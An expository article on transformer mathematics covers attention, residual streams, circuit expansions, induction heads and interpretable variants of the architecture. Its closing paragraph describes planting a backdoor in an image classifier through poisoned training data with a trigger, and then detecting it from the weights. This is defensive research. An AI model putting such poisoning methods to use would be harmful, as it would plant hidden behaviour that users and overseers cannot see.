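# The mathematics of the transformer and what it can explain about language models

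## What a transformer computes and the senses in which it is simple

A transformer is a neural network that represents a text as a sequence of vectors, one for each position, and passes them through a stack of layers with the same structure. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2017 for machine translation, and essentially every large language model now uses this design, including the GPT, Claude and Gemini families. Given a text, a language model assigns a probability to each word that might come next. *Mathematics of LLMs 2026* (2026) gives the example of "The cat sat on the", after which "mat" and "floor" might get high probabilities and "purple" a low one.

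A few lines of linear algebra define the whole network, but nobody can derive from them what a trained model will do. In *Large Language Models*, a set of lectures for mathematicians and physicists, Douglas (2023) called it amazing that "a model defined by a few short equations" could solve mathematical word problems after training only to predict the next word, and conceded that nobody really understood how. How much of this mathematicians can explain depends on the question they are asked, and the questions make sense only once the computation is clear.

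### From text to next-token probabilities

Nearly all current language models are decoder-only transformers, so the computation at each position can use only that position and the ones before it. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) gives the formulas for every component but one. Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* implements a small network of this type in 200 lines of plain Python, including the code to train it on about 32,000 first names and then generate new ones ("kamon", "karia"). The network is small enough that one can count every number in it.

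The first step is to cut the text into tokens, the units the model reads and predicts. Microgpt has 27 tokens, which are the 26 letters and a marker for the beginning and end of a name. Production models have a vocabulary of around 100,000 tokens, in which a common word such as "the" is a single token and a rare word is split into several.

Each token in the vocabulary has its own learned vector of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is the width of the network. The embedding step looks up the vector for the token $w_i$ at position $i$ and adds a second vector that encodes the position:

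$$x_i^{(0)} = \mathrm{WE}(w_i) + \mathrm{PE}(i)$$

(Most recent models skip the second vector and build position into the attention step instead.) From here on, the network keeps one vector of length $d$ for each position, and every layer adds to it. Researchers call this vector the residual stream.

A layer has two parts. The first is attention, which moves information between positions. An attention head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices, to get a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. It then scores every earlier position $j$ against the current position $i$, turns the scores into weights, and takes the weighted average of the values:

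$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{key}}}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad y_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

The middle formula is the softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. The restriction to $j \le i$ is the mask that makes the network a decoder.

Suppose three positions have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the values at those positions were the single numbers 1, 0 and −1 (in a real head they are vectors), the weighted average would be 0.67 × 1 + 0.24 × 0 + 0.09 × (−1), or about 0.58. The head has mostly copied the value from the position with the highest score, with a little of the others mixed in.

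Training depends on the division by $\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{key}}}$. A dot product of two vectors with $d_{\mathrm{key}}$ independent entries of unit variance has a typical size of $\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{key}}}$, so without the division wide heads would produce large scores. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that large scores push the softmax into a region where its gradients nearly vanish. In the example, scores of 20, 10 and 0 would put 99.995% of the weight on the first position, and a small change in any score would then barely affect the output.

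Each layer runs several attention heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, and adds their outputs. Attention is the only part of the network that moves information from one position to another, a point Karpathy stresses.

The second part of the layer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, sets every negative entry to zero (the function ReLU), and multiplies by another:

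$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

The intermediate vector is usually four times as long as $x$. Many models use a smoother function in place of ReLU.

Neither part overwrites the residual stream. Each adds its output to what was there, and in most current designs each first rescales its input, so that a full layer comes to

$$x \leftarrow x + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{norm}(x)), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{norm}(x))$$

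In microgpt the rescaling divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, $\mathrm{norm}(x)_k = x_k / \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_j x_j^2 + \varepsilon}$, with a tiny $\varepsilon$ to prevent division by zero. The older version, layer normalisation, also subtracts the mean. Normalisation is used to keep the numbers from growing or shrinking as they pass through the layers. Kolaitis and Sengupta leave it out, and they warn that it can change what a transformer is able to compute "drastically", depending on how one models it. So a theorem about a transformer without normalisation may not hold for GPT.

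After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into logits, one score $z_t$ for each token $t$ in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

The user sets the temperature $T$. At $T = 1$, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, as before, and at $T = 0.5$ they give about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The program then draws a token at random with these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Everything before the draw is deterministic, so the same text, weights and temperature give the same probabilities, at least in exact arithmetic.

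The network predicts one token at a time, but its predictions together define a probability for a whole text. As Douglas sets out, the chance of "the cat went outside" is the chance of "the", times the chance of "cat" after "the", times the chance of "went" after "the cat", times the chance of "outside" after "the cat went". A text that the loop generates at $T = 1$ is therefore a sample from the distribution that the network encodes.

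### Where the weights come from

The entries of the matrices start as small random numbers, and training adjusts them. For each position in a training text, the program computes $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. This quantity is zero if the network was certain of the right token, and grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. The loss is the average of this quantity over many positions.

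Gradient descent then changes every weight $\theta$ a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \frac{\partial \mathrm{Loss}}{\partial \theta}$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. In practice most teams use a refinement, and microgpt uses the one called Adam, which replaces the raw derivative with a running average of recent derivatives and divides it by the square root of a running average of their squares.

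The derivatives come from the chain rule. Karpathy's toy example is $L = ab + a$ with $a = 2$ and $b = 3$. The variable $a$ affects $L$ along two paths, one with slope $b = 3$ and one with slope 1. The derivative is their sum, 4, so raising $a$ by 0.001 raises $L$ by about 0.004. Backpropagation applies the same rule to all the weights together, working from the loss back to the inputs.

Before training, microgpt does no better than guessing uniformly among 27 tokens, which gives a loss of $\log 27 \approx 3.3$. After 1,000 training steps, which take about a minute on a laptop, the loss is about 2.37. This is equivalent to guessing uniformly among about 11 tokens ($e^{2.37} \approx 10.7$), so the network has learned a little about names.

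Companies that build commercial models turn a text predictor into a chatbot by training it further, first on curated conversations and then on its own answers, which have been scored. They also change many parts of the design for speed and stability. According to Karpathy, none of this changes the core algorithm.

### Four meanings of "simple"

People who call the transformer simple may mean that its description is short, its operations are elementary, its structure can be divided into parts, or its behaviour is predictable. Evidence for one of these properties is often weak evidence for another.

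The description is certainly short. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* supplies the usual figure: the essentially complete pseudocode in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) takes about 50 lines, against thousands of lines of real source code. (Oddly, five years after the invention of the transformer, it seems that nobody had published pseudocode for any variant before.) But the 50 lines describe a template, and a trained model is the template together with its weights. The number of weights is easy to estimate. Attention in one layer needs four matrices of size $d \times d$, and the MLP needs two of size $4d \times d$, which makes $12d^2$ per layer and

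$$N \approx 12 \, L \, d^2$$

for $L$ layers. With one layer of width 16, microgpt has 3,072 weights of this kind, and its embedding and output tables hold the remaining 1,120 of its 4,192. For GPT-3, the model that OpenAI described in 2020, with 96 layers and a width of 12,288, the formula gives about 174 billion.

The weights can also be described by giving the training program, the data and the seed of the random number generator. Karpathy fixes the seed, so anyone who runs his script on the same names should get the same 4,192 numbers. For a large model, though, this description is long because the data run to trillions of tokens. Someone could also know how to produce the weights without knowing what they do.

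If Karpathy is right that his script microgpt and ChatGPT share one core algorithm, that algorithm alone cannot explain why microgpt produces "karia" and ChatGPT answers questions about law. An untrained network also uses the same equations, but it produces noise. The explanation must involve the size, the data or the weights.

A transformer's description is short, and its operations are elementary. Microgpt's entire computation, including training, uses only addition, multiplication, powers, logarithms, exponentials and ReLU, whose derivatives a first-year student can write down. Real systems apply the same operations to large arrays of numbers in parallel.

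A transformer can be only partly separated into pieces. Each attention head and MLP adds its output to the residual stream, so the final vector is a sum with one term for each of them, and researchers can study the terms one at a time. But the terms are not independent, because each depends on the earlier ones through softmaxes, ReLUs and normalisations, which are nonlinear.

That leaves behaviour, and here the inference from "simple" fails outright. The standard counterexample is a cellular automaton: a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which every cell takes a new value at each step that depends only on itself and its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible patterns, so a table with eight entries gives the complete rule. In the one known as Rule 30, which Stephen Wolfram published in 1983, the new value is

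$$\text{left} \;\mathrm{XOR}\; (\text{centre} \;\mathrm{OR}\; \text{right})$$

Starting from a single 1 among zeros, Wolfram's Rule 30 produces the rows 111, 11001, 1101111 and 110010001. The column under the starting cell begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and looks random. Whether it ever begins to repeat was still an open question in 2019, 36 years after Wolfram published the rule, when he was offering prize money for an answer. Matthew Cook proved that a related rule, Rule 110, can carry out any computation given a suitable starting row, so no algorithm can answer every question about its long-run behaviour.

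Rule 30 has no weights or training data and takes far fewer than 50 lines to describe, yet its behaviour is unpredictable. So we can't tell how a rule will behave just from knowing that it is short and made of elementary steps. Many rules in the same family are predictable (Rule 254 just fills the row with 1s, outward from the start), and Rule 30 does not show that transformers resemble it. Computational irreducibility, the idea that the behaviour of some systems can't be worked out faster than by running them, is a stronger claim and needs its own argument.

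### Tao's statement of the puzzle

In a December 2025 interview for The INTO THE IMPOSSIBLE Podcast's *Terry Tao*, the physicist Brian Keating asked the mathematician Terence Tao whether the mathematics behind these models, which is mostly matrix multiplication, is really that complicated. Tao said it is not. Training and running a large language model, he said, requires only matrix multiplication and a little calculus, which an undergraduate mathematics major already knows. He is surprised that the models work really well for certain tasks and not for others, and that nobody has even rough rules for predicting which, so people have to find out by experiment.

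Tao traced part of the difficulty to the data. Probability theory handles completely random strings of zeros and ones very well, and strings with a rigid pattern, such as 101010, are also easy. English text lies in between, since it is far from random but only partly predictable. "We don't have good mathematics for partially structured objects," Tao said. He compared the problem to physics, which has good theories of single atoms and of smooth bulk matter but much weaker ones for things of intermediate size, such as a living cell.

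Tao offered this judgement in conversation, not as a result, and it is somewhat too broad. Information theory does cover sources between pure noise and pure repetition, and gives each of them an entropy, a number for how unpredictable it is on average. But entropy doesn't identify which regularities make the text predictable, and a model presumably has to learn particular regularities to do one task and not another. Engineers also predict some things about large models before they build them. Karpathy mentions that teams choose the settings for a big run by running many small experiments, with the help of scaling laws, which are empirical formulas that relate a model's loss to its size and data. Forecasting the average loss is still far from forecasting which tasks the model will manage, which is the kind of forecast Tao finds missing.

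### What a theorem can be about

Much confusion about "the mathematics of language models" comes from treating three different questions as one. A small example shows how they differ. In names, "u" tends to follow "q", and Karpathy lists this among the regularities that a trained microgpt captures.

- Expressivity concerns what the network can compute: does any setting of the weights make it predict "u" after "q"? Here the answer is an easy yes. Set all the matrices inside the layer and the position vectors to zero, point the embedding of "q" along one axis, and give the output row for "u" a large entry on that axis and every other row a zero there.
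- Learnability concerns what training finds: does gradient descent, from a random start and with these 32,000 names, arrive at weights that do this? The construction by hand is no help, since training may never come near it.
- The explanation of one model concerns a particular set of weights: given these 4,192 numbers, by what route does "q" raise the probability of "u"? The route may go through the embedding alone, or through the MLP, or through a head that attends to the current letter, and two runs with different seeds may differ.

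A proof that no weights let a transformer compute some function applies to every model that fits the proof's assumptions, however it was trained. A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that any particular trained model has them. A full account of one model's weights may not hold for the next model.

In his interview, Tao describes a neural network (an ordinary one, not a language model) that researchers trained on a database of about a million knots. It predicted one numerical property of a knot, its signature, from about 20 others. It was right about 90% of the time, and nobody knew why. The researchers then varied the inputs one by one, found that only three mattered much, and used this to work out a formula that they could prove. The opaque network thus led to real mathematics, but the theorem is about knots and doesn't explain the network's weights.

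The first thing to establish about any result is whether it describes an idealised network with parts removed or sizes sent to infinity, the actual weights of a trained model, or the data. Readers also need to know what it assumes, what it predicts, and whether anyone has tested the prediction on a trained model. Such tests are harder than they sound, because outsiders can test a claim about weights only on models whose weights they can get. Douglas thought that understanding a language model should be far easier than understanding a brain, because researchers know its inner workings fully and can run any experiment they like. But he added in a footnote that researchers had lost this access to the most advanced model in March 2023, when OpenAI withheld the weights and even the design of GPT-4.

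The framework of Kolaitis and Sengupta illustrates the four checks. It describes an idealised family of networks with a fixed number of layers, inputs of any length, and numbers whose precision may grow with the logarithm of that length. A real model has a fixed window (256,000 tokens, say) and fixed-precision arithmetic. The framework's predictions concern which sets of strings the idealised networks can recognise, and do not cover training. To learn whether a limit of this kind appears in practice, someone has to train a model on the task and observe where it fails.

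## Splitting the network into additive paths

Researchers can also start from the weights of a trained model and rearrange the formulas to make those weights interpretable. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic did this for transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. They rewrote the network from a product of layers into a sum of paths from the input tokens to the logits. They acknowledge that most of the algebra was already known. Their contribution was to apply it to trained weights, which led them to the induction head, a mechanism with which a model repeats patterns from earlier in its prompt.

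### Rewriting an attention head

The method works because, apart from normalisation, every layer uses the residual stream linearly. A layer multiplies the stream by one matrix to get its input and multiplies its result by another matrix before adding it back. Since the stream is a running sum, the input to a later part splits into one term for the embedding and one for each earlier part. If an earlier part writes through a matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ and a later part reads through $W_{\text{in}}$, the product $W_{\text{in}}W_{\text{out}}$ gives the connection between them, however many layers separate them. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights.

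A single head also simplifies. Its output at position $i$ is a weighted average of the values $v_j = W_V x_j$, multiplied by $W_O$. Since $W_O$ is linear, it can move inside the sum:

$$y_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} W_V x_j = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\,(W_O W_V)\,x_j$$

The attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ determine which positions the head copies from, and the single matrix $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ determines what it copies. Write $A$ for the table of all the attention weights and $x$ for the vectors of all positions stacked in one long column. The whole head is then

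$$h(x) = (A \otimes W_{OV})\,x$$

The symbol $\otimes$ is the tensor product, which replaces each entry of $A$ with that entry times the matrix $W_{OV}$. With two positions, the second of which puts 0.3 of its attention on the first and 0.7 on itself, this gives

$$A \otimes W_{OV} = \begin{pmatrix} W_{OV} & 0 \\ 0.3\,W_{OV} & 0.7\,W_{OV} \end{pmatrix}$$

The scores behind the attention weights also depend on one combined matrix, $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$. The score of position $j$ for position $i$ is $x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$, up to the constant factor $\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{key}}}$. A query or a key means little on its own, because doubling $W_Q$ and halving $W_K$ would change every query and key without changing any score.

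In the small models that Elhage and colleagues studied, the stream is typically 768 wide and each head 64 wide, so $W_{QK}$ has 768 × 768 entries but a rank of at most 64. Trained heads may be simpler still. O'Desky (2026), in *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, summarised the query-key matrices of trained large language models by a few numbers that do not change when the stream is rotated, and found that these summaries cluster near those of rank-one matrices. With a rank-one matrix the score is $(a \cdot x_i)(b \cdot x_j)$, so it would depend on one property of the current position and one property of the source. But a matrix can have nearly the same summary as a rank-one matrix without acting like one on real text, so the clustering is only weak evidence that trained heads are this simple. O'Desky also proved that, for generic weights, the symmetric part of a query-key matrix has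 as many positive as negative eigenvalues. This holds whether or not the weights are trained, so unlike the clustering, it is not evidence about the effects of training.

A head is not a linear map only because of the softmax, which makes $A$ depend on $x$. In a thought experiment, Elhage and colleagues run the model on a text and record every attention pattern, then run it again, forcing each head to use its recorded pattern. On the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens. Another text has different attention patterns and therefore a different linear function.

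### Bigrams and skip-trigrams

With the attention patterns frozen, the network is a product with one factor per layer, which expands like $(1+a)(1+b) = 1 + a + b + ab$. Let $W_E$ be the embedding matrix and $W_U$ the output matrix that gives the logits.

A transformer with no layers computes $W_U W_E$. It can't move information between positions, so it can only predict the next token from the current one. Its matrix is a table of bigrams (pairs of neighbouring tokens). The hand-built network that puts "u" after "q" was a network of this kind. The same term appears in every larger transformer as the path that skips all the layers. There it tends to hold pairs that general rules of grammar don't cover, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

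One layer of attention heads adds one term for each head $h$:

$$T = \mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U W_E \;+\; \sum_h A^h \otimes \left( W_U W_{OV}^h W_E \right)$$

where $\mathrm{Id}$ is the identity, which leaves every position where it is. The pattern $A^h$ comes from the scores $W_E^\top W_{QK}^h W_E$. Both of these matrices have one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary, so their entries are about tokens instead of abstract coordinates. Elhage and colleagues call $W_E^\top W_{QK}^h W_E$ the QK circuit, and an entry in it gives the score when one token is the current token and another is the source. In the OV circuit, $W_U W_{OV}^h W_E$, an entry gives the change in the logit of one token if the head attends to another.

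When each table has a large entry for the same source token, the entries form a skip-trigram, which consists of a source token somewhere earlier in the text, the current token, and a likely next token. In one trained model, "Israel" earlier in the text and "K" as the current token raise the logit of "nes", as in Knesset, Israel's parliament. Many other skip-trigrams copy earlier text. A less common name such as "Ralph" is often a single token after a space but splits into "R" and "alph" without one, and some heads attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and predict "alph".

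Elhage and colleagues computed the eigenvalues of each OV circuit to count the copying heads without going through billions of entries. An eigenvector is a combination of tokens that the circuit maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. If the eigenvalue is positive, attending to those tokens raises the logits of the same tokens. A random matrix should have about as many positive as negative eigenvalues. In the one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads had eigenvalues positive enough to count as copying heads, and inspecting the tables by hand led to the same conclusion.

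Positive eigenvalues are good evidence of copying but not proof of it. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & -4 \\ 2 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

has eigenvalues 1 and 3, yet the first token lowers its own logit. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, so they guarantee copying only on average.

The tables also explain a type of mistake. One head of a one-layer model can raise "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at", but it also raises "bay" after "keep … in" and "mind" after "keep … at". This happens because the current token affects only how much the head attends to "keep", not what the head copies from it. Suppose "in" attends to "keep" with weight $p$ and "at" with weight $q$, and attending fully to "keep" adds $m$ to the logit of "mind" and $b$ to that of "bay". The two correct boosts are $pm$ and $qb$, and the two wrong ones are $pb$ and $qm$. Both pairs have the same product,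 $pqmb$, so the head can't make both wrong boosts small while keeping both correct ones large. Other parts of the model can compensate, for instance if the bigram table lowers "bay" after "in". Elhage and colleagues often saw such bugs in the trained heads, but did not measure how much they increased the loss.

This prediction about behaviour follows from the form of the network, and the weights of trained models confirm it, at least at this tiny scale. But a one-layer model is more than a list of skip-trigrams, because the effect of each one depends on what else is in the text. Attention weights sum to one, so a head that attends more to one token attends less to the others.

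A sum of skip-trigrams cannot solve the following small puzzle. The text is "a" or "b", then "c" or "d", then a question mark. The right answer is "yes" after "ac" and "bd", and "no" after "ad" and "bc". A sum of skip-trigrams gives each letter a fixed score towards "yes", say $f$ for the first letter and $g$ for the second. To give the right answers, $f(a)+g(c)$ and $f(b)+g(d)$ must be positive, while $f(a)+g(d)$ and $f(b)+g(c)$ must be negative. But each pair of sums adds up to the same total, $f(a)+f(b)+g(c)+g(d)$, which cannot be both positive and negative.

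Two attention heads in one layer can solve the task. The first puts nearly all its attention on "b" if there is one, and copies nothing from it. Otherwise it attends to the second letter and writes "yes" for "c" and "no" for "d". The second head treats "a" the way the first treats "b", and otherwise writes "no" for "c" and "yes" for "d". Nobody could work this out from the entries for "c" and "d" alone. So knowing what an entry does in practice requires knowing which tokens tend to occur together in real text, which the weights don't directly contain.

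### Two layers and the induction head

With two layers, the expansion has a new kind of term. Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024), in *Formulation*, a set of lecture notes, give the rule that produces it:

$$(A^{2} \otimes W_{OV}^{2})(A^{1} \otimes W_{OV}^{1}) = A^{2}A^{1} \otimes W_{OV}^{2}W_{OV}^{1}$$

The superscripts 1 and 2 denote heads in the first and second layers. The product has the same form as a single head, so Elhage and colleagues call it a virtual attention head. If both heads attend to the previous token, the virtual head copies from two tokens back. If one attends to the subject of a clause and the other to the previous clause, the virtual head can copy from the subject of the previous clause.

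This is V-composition, in which an earlier head changes the values that a later head copies. *Formalizing composition* also describes Q-composition and K-composition, in which the earlier head changes the later head's queries or keys. These two change where the later head attends, so freezing the attention patterns hides them, and one has to expand the attention scores to see them. After the first layer, the vector at each position is the sum of its embedding and the output of each first-layer head. A second-layer score multiplies two of these vectors together, so with 12 first-layer heads it splits into 13 × 13 = 169 terms.

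One of the terms makes an induction head. Suppose a first-layer head always attends to the previous token. Through K-composition, it contributes

$$x_i^\top \, W_{QK} W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} \, x_{j-1}$$

to the score of position $j$ for position $i$, where the $x$'s are now plain embeddings. The term compares the current token with the token *before* position $j$. If the combined matrix gives high scores to matching tokens, the second-layer head attends to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

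On the text "A B C A", with a start marker in front, it works like this.

1. In the first layer, the previous-token head copies each token one position forward. The position of B now holds its own embedding and, in a different subspace, a trace of A.
2. In the second layer, the query from the final A matches that trace, so the head attends to the position of B. (The earlier A doesn't match, because its trace is of the start marker.)
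3. The head's OV circuit is a copying circuit, so the logit of B goes up.

If a match scores 8, the start marker 3 and every other position 0, the softmax at the final A puts about 99% of the weight on B. At C, nothing matches, so about 87% of the weight goes to the start marker. Trained heads also seem to attend to this marker when there is no pattern to repeat. They copy almost nothing from it, so they have little effect in those cases.

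A one-layer model can't do this in general. Its keys depend only on the token at each position and on the position itself, so no head can attend to B on the basis that A came before it. The model can only copy B to places where training statistics already make B plausible. This suggests that a repeated sequence of random tokens would be a hard test for induction heads, since statistics about English don't help there. Elhage and colleagues ran their two-layer model on a random sequence repeated three times, and the induction heads still attended to the right positions.

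"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" also tests this explanation against the weights. If the explanation is right, both the OV circuit and the matching term in the attention scores should have mostly positive eigenvalues, and in all the induction heads both did. The heads were chosen for their strong K-composition, which could also have occurred with negative eigenvalues, so the test wasn't circular.

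At first, the second-layer heads in this model seemed to use only one first-layer head, the previous-token head. That result was due to a bug in the team's linear algebra library, and a later correction showed that two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The three steps above are therefore the minimal version of the mechanism, and the trained version is somewhat more complicated even in a two-layer model.

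According to Elhage and colleagues, large language models also form many induction heads through K-composition with a previous-token head. Induction heads appear outside Anthropic's models and English text as well. Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2025) report in *Attention with Markov* that transformers with two or more layers consistently develop them on Markov chains, artificial sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before. The expansion explains how an induction head works, but not why training produces one.

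### How much the exact formula explains

Elhage and colleagues asked themselves whether they "fully understand" one-layer models, and gave a qualified yes. They understand such a model in the way that one understands a giant linear regression or a large database. No algorithm remains hidden, and every parameter has a meaning in terms of tokens, but there is far too much for anyone to hold in their head. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single expanded OV circuit has about 2.5 billion entries. For all 12 heads, the QK and OV circuits and the bigram table come to over 60 billion, roughly 800 times the number of weights in the model. (In practice one keeps the matrices in factored form, and computes the eigenvalues from a 64 × 64 matrix.)

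The claim that "no algorithm remains hidden" is too strong, because a model that solved the letter puzzle would contain a small algorithm that no list of skip-trigrams includes. Redundancy is another obstacle, as the paper mentions. An entry may be zero just because another head already does the same job.

The number of terms grows exponentially with depth. At each layer, a path either skips the heads or goes through one of them, so a model of 12 layers with 12 heads each has $13^{12}$ paths, or about $2 \times 10^{13}$, not counting those through MLPs. About three quarters of these go through 11 or 12 heads. If long paths hardly matter, almost all the terms can be dropped, but we can't tell from the algebra whether they matter.

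Elhage and colleagues measured this without listing the paths by running the model repeatedly with its attention patterns frozen, each time feeding in the head outputs saved from the previous run. Each run adds paths that are one head longer, so the drop in loss from one run to the next shows how much those paths contribute. In their two-layer model, the paths through two heads made little difference, but they expected such paths to matter more in large models. The test doesn't measure the effects of Q- and K-composition, because these change the attention patterns, which the test holds fixed.

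The formula also leaves out two parts of a real transformer. Layer normalisation is the easier one to deal with. It subtracts the mean, which is linear, and divides by the vector's size, which multiplies every path through that layer by the same number. The output is therefore still a sum of paths. But that number changes with the text, and paths that go through different layers are hard to compare.

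The division also lets information that a head ignores affect everything the head reads, by changing the vector's size. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) measured this effect in models trained to add numbers. About 90% of the vectors had sizes within 20% of a central value. Artificially changing the sizes by about 10% made attention jump to a different token about 1% of the time. So treating the paths as independent looks like a good approximation in these models, though addition is a much narrower task than language.

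The MLPs are a much bigger gap, since they hold $8d^2$ of the $12d^2$ weights in each layer, or two thirds. Many heads also take MLP outputs as input, so Elhage and colleagues estimated that their method could account for less than the remaining third of a large model. The method does work for part of an MLP, because the input to each neuron is a sum over paths and the neurons' outputs add up. But the activation function in between can't be split into a sum over paths. If one path contributes 3 to a neuron and another contributes −2, ReLU gives 1 for the sum, but applying ReLU to each contribution and then adding gives 3.

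### Exact formulas that include the MLPs

One way to include the MLPs is to turn them into attention heads. *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads* (2023) proves that this can be done using one head of width 1 for each neuron, a "bias token" and an unusual mask. Suppose a head can attend only to the current position, with score $s$, and a bias token, with score 0. The softmax gives the current position a weight of $e^s/(e^s+1)$. If the value there is also $s$ and the value at the bias token is 0, the head outputs $s\,e^s/(e^s+1)$, a smooth version of ReLU that many models use.

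The equivalence is exact, but it doesn't make the network easier to understand. A single MLP in GPT-3 has 49,152 neurons, so it would become 49,152 heads. The nonlinearity has moved into the attention patterns, so freezing them means freezing the state of every neuron.

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, took the freezing idea all the way, in full-sized models with their MLPs and normalisation. For one given text, he holds constant the attention weights, the divisors in the normalisation and the nonlinear factor in each activation function. What remains is linear, so the final vector is a sum with one matrix for each input token:

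$$y = \sum_i J_i \, x_i$$

In tests on Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, the method reproduced the models' output with a relative error of about $10^{-6}$ at 32-bit precision. He applied it to models of up to 70 billion parameters without having to retrain or alter them.

The matrices had very low rank. Llama 3.2 3B continues "The bridge out of Marin is the" with "most". For this prompt, the matrices' leading output directions correspond to words such as "most" and "one", and the input directions correspond to words such as "bridge" and "Marin".

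However, the formula holds only for that one text, and Golden says it fails even for nearby inputs. For example, the activation function Swish computes $x$ times $\sigma(x) = e^x/(e^x+1)$. At $x = 2$, the factor $\sigma(x)$ is 0.88, and if we freeze it there, the function becomes $0.88x$. This gives the correct value, 1.76, at 2, but at −2 it gives −1.76 instead of −0.24. The slope at $x = 2$ is also wrong, 0.88 instead of 1.09, so the frozen formula doesn't correctly predict the effect of even a slight change in the input.

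The tiny error is also weaker evidence than it looks. For any nonzero input vector and any output vector, infinitely many matrices map the first to the second, and at least one of them has rank one. The small error confirms that the arithmetic is right. Showing that these particular matrices reveal how the model arrived at its answer requires separate evidence, such as changing the model or the text and checking whether the output changes as the matrices predict.

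*TensorLens* (2026) has a similar construction. For a given input, it writes the whole transformer as a single array with four indices, which gives the effect of every coordinate at every input position on every coordinate at every output position. This replaces the usual practice of averaging attention patterns across heads and layers by some rule of thumb. With 1,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, the array would have about $1.7 \times 10^{13}$ entries, and each new text would need its own array.

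To get a formula that holds for all inputs, one can change the network instead. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, replaced the activation function with a plain product. Each neuron multiplies two linear functions of its input, $(w \cdot x)(v \cdot x)$. Any output of the layer is then a quadratic form, and linear algebra splits it exactly into squares:

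$$x^\top Q\, x = \sum_i \lambda_i \,(v_i \cdot x)^2$$

where the $v_i$ are the eigenvectors of $Q$ (its symmetric part, strictly) and the $\lambda_i$ are its eigenvalues. No text is needed to compute them.

The simplest case is a neuron that multiplies two inputs, $x_1 x_2$. It has two eigenvalues, ½ and −½, with eigenvectors along $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$. The squared terms along these directions cancel when only one input is active but not when both are, so the neuron works like a logical AND.

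Pearce and colleagues found a circuit of this shape in a six-layer model trained on children's stories. They call one output of an MLP the "not-good" feature. It raises the logits of positive words such as "good" when the current token is a negation such as "not" and other inputs to the MLP favour negative words. It has one large positive eigenvalue, 0.62, and one large negative one, −0.66. Without a negation, those other inputs activate both eigenvectors about equally, and the effects cancel. The top two eigenvectors alone predict the output with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 when it is active. The researchers say they cherry-picked this circuit, but two eigenvectors were also enough for a correlation above 0.75 on most of the outputs they examined in larger models, which had up to 16 layers.

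Without the standard activation function, the bilinear models performed almost as well as standard ones, reaching the same loss for the same training time and a marginally higher loss for the same data. A greater difficulty is that someone has to choose which outputs to analyse. In deep models, Pearce and colleagues took them from sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to find meaningful directions in a model's activations. These depend on a set of texts, so the analysis no longer comes from the weights alone. The formula also covers only one MLP at a time and does not include the softmax attention between MLPs.

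Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, removed the softmax as well. Their attention weight is the product of two plain scores, so the whole network is a polynomial in its inputs, with coefficients determined by the network's weights. An attention layer has degree 5 and an MLP has degree 2. Degrees multiply from layer to layer, so 12 layers, each with attention and an MLP, would give a polynomial of degree $10^{12}$. That is too large to write out, but some of its properties can be computed layer by layer. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compute a similarity score between two networks that equals 1 exactly when they are the same function up to a positive factor.

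They tested it on an image classifier with a backdoor. In 10% of the training images, they added a small black diamond in one corner and changed the label to "9". The trained network classified 96% of the images with a diamond as a 9, while its accuracy on ordinary images did not reveal the backdoor. Comparing outputs on ordinary images barely separated the network before the backdoor from the network after it (a gap of 0.09 in average similarity). The score from the weights separated them more clearly (0.24), and more clearly still when restricted to the output for "9" (0.43). The per-text formulas can't do this, since one would have to know about the diamond to pick the right image.

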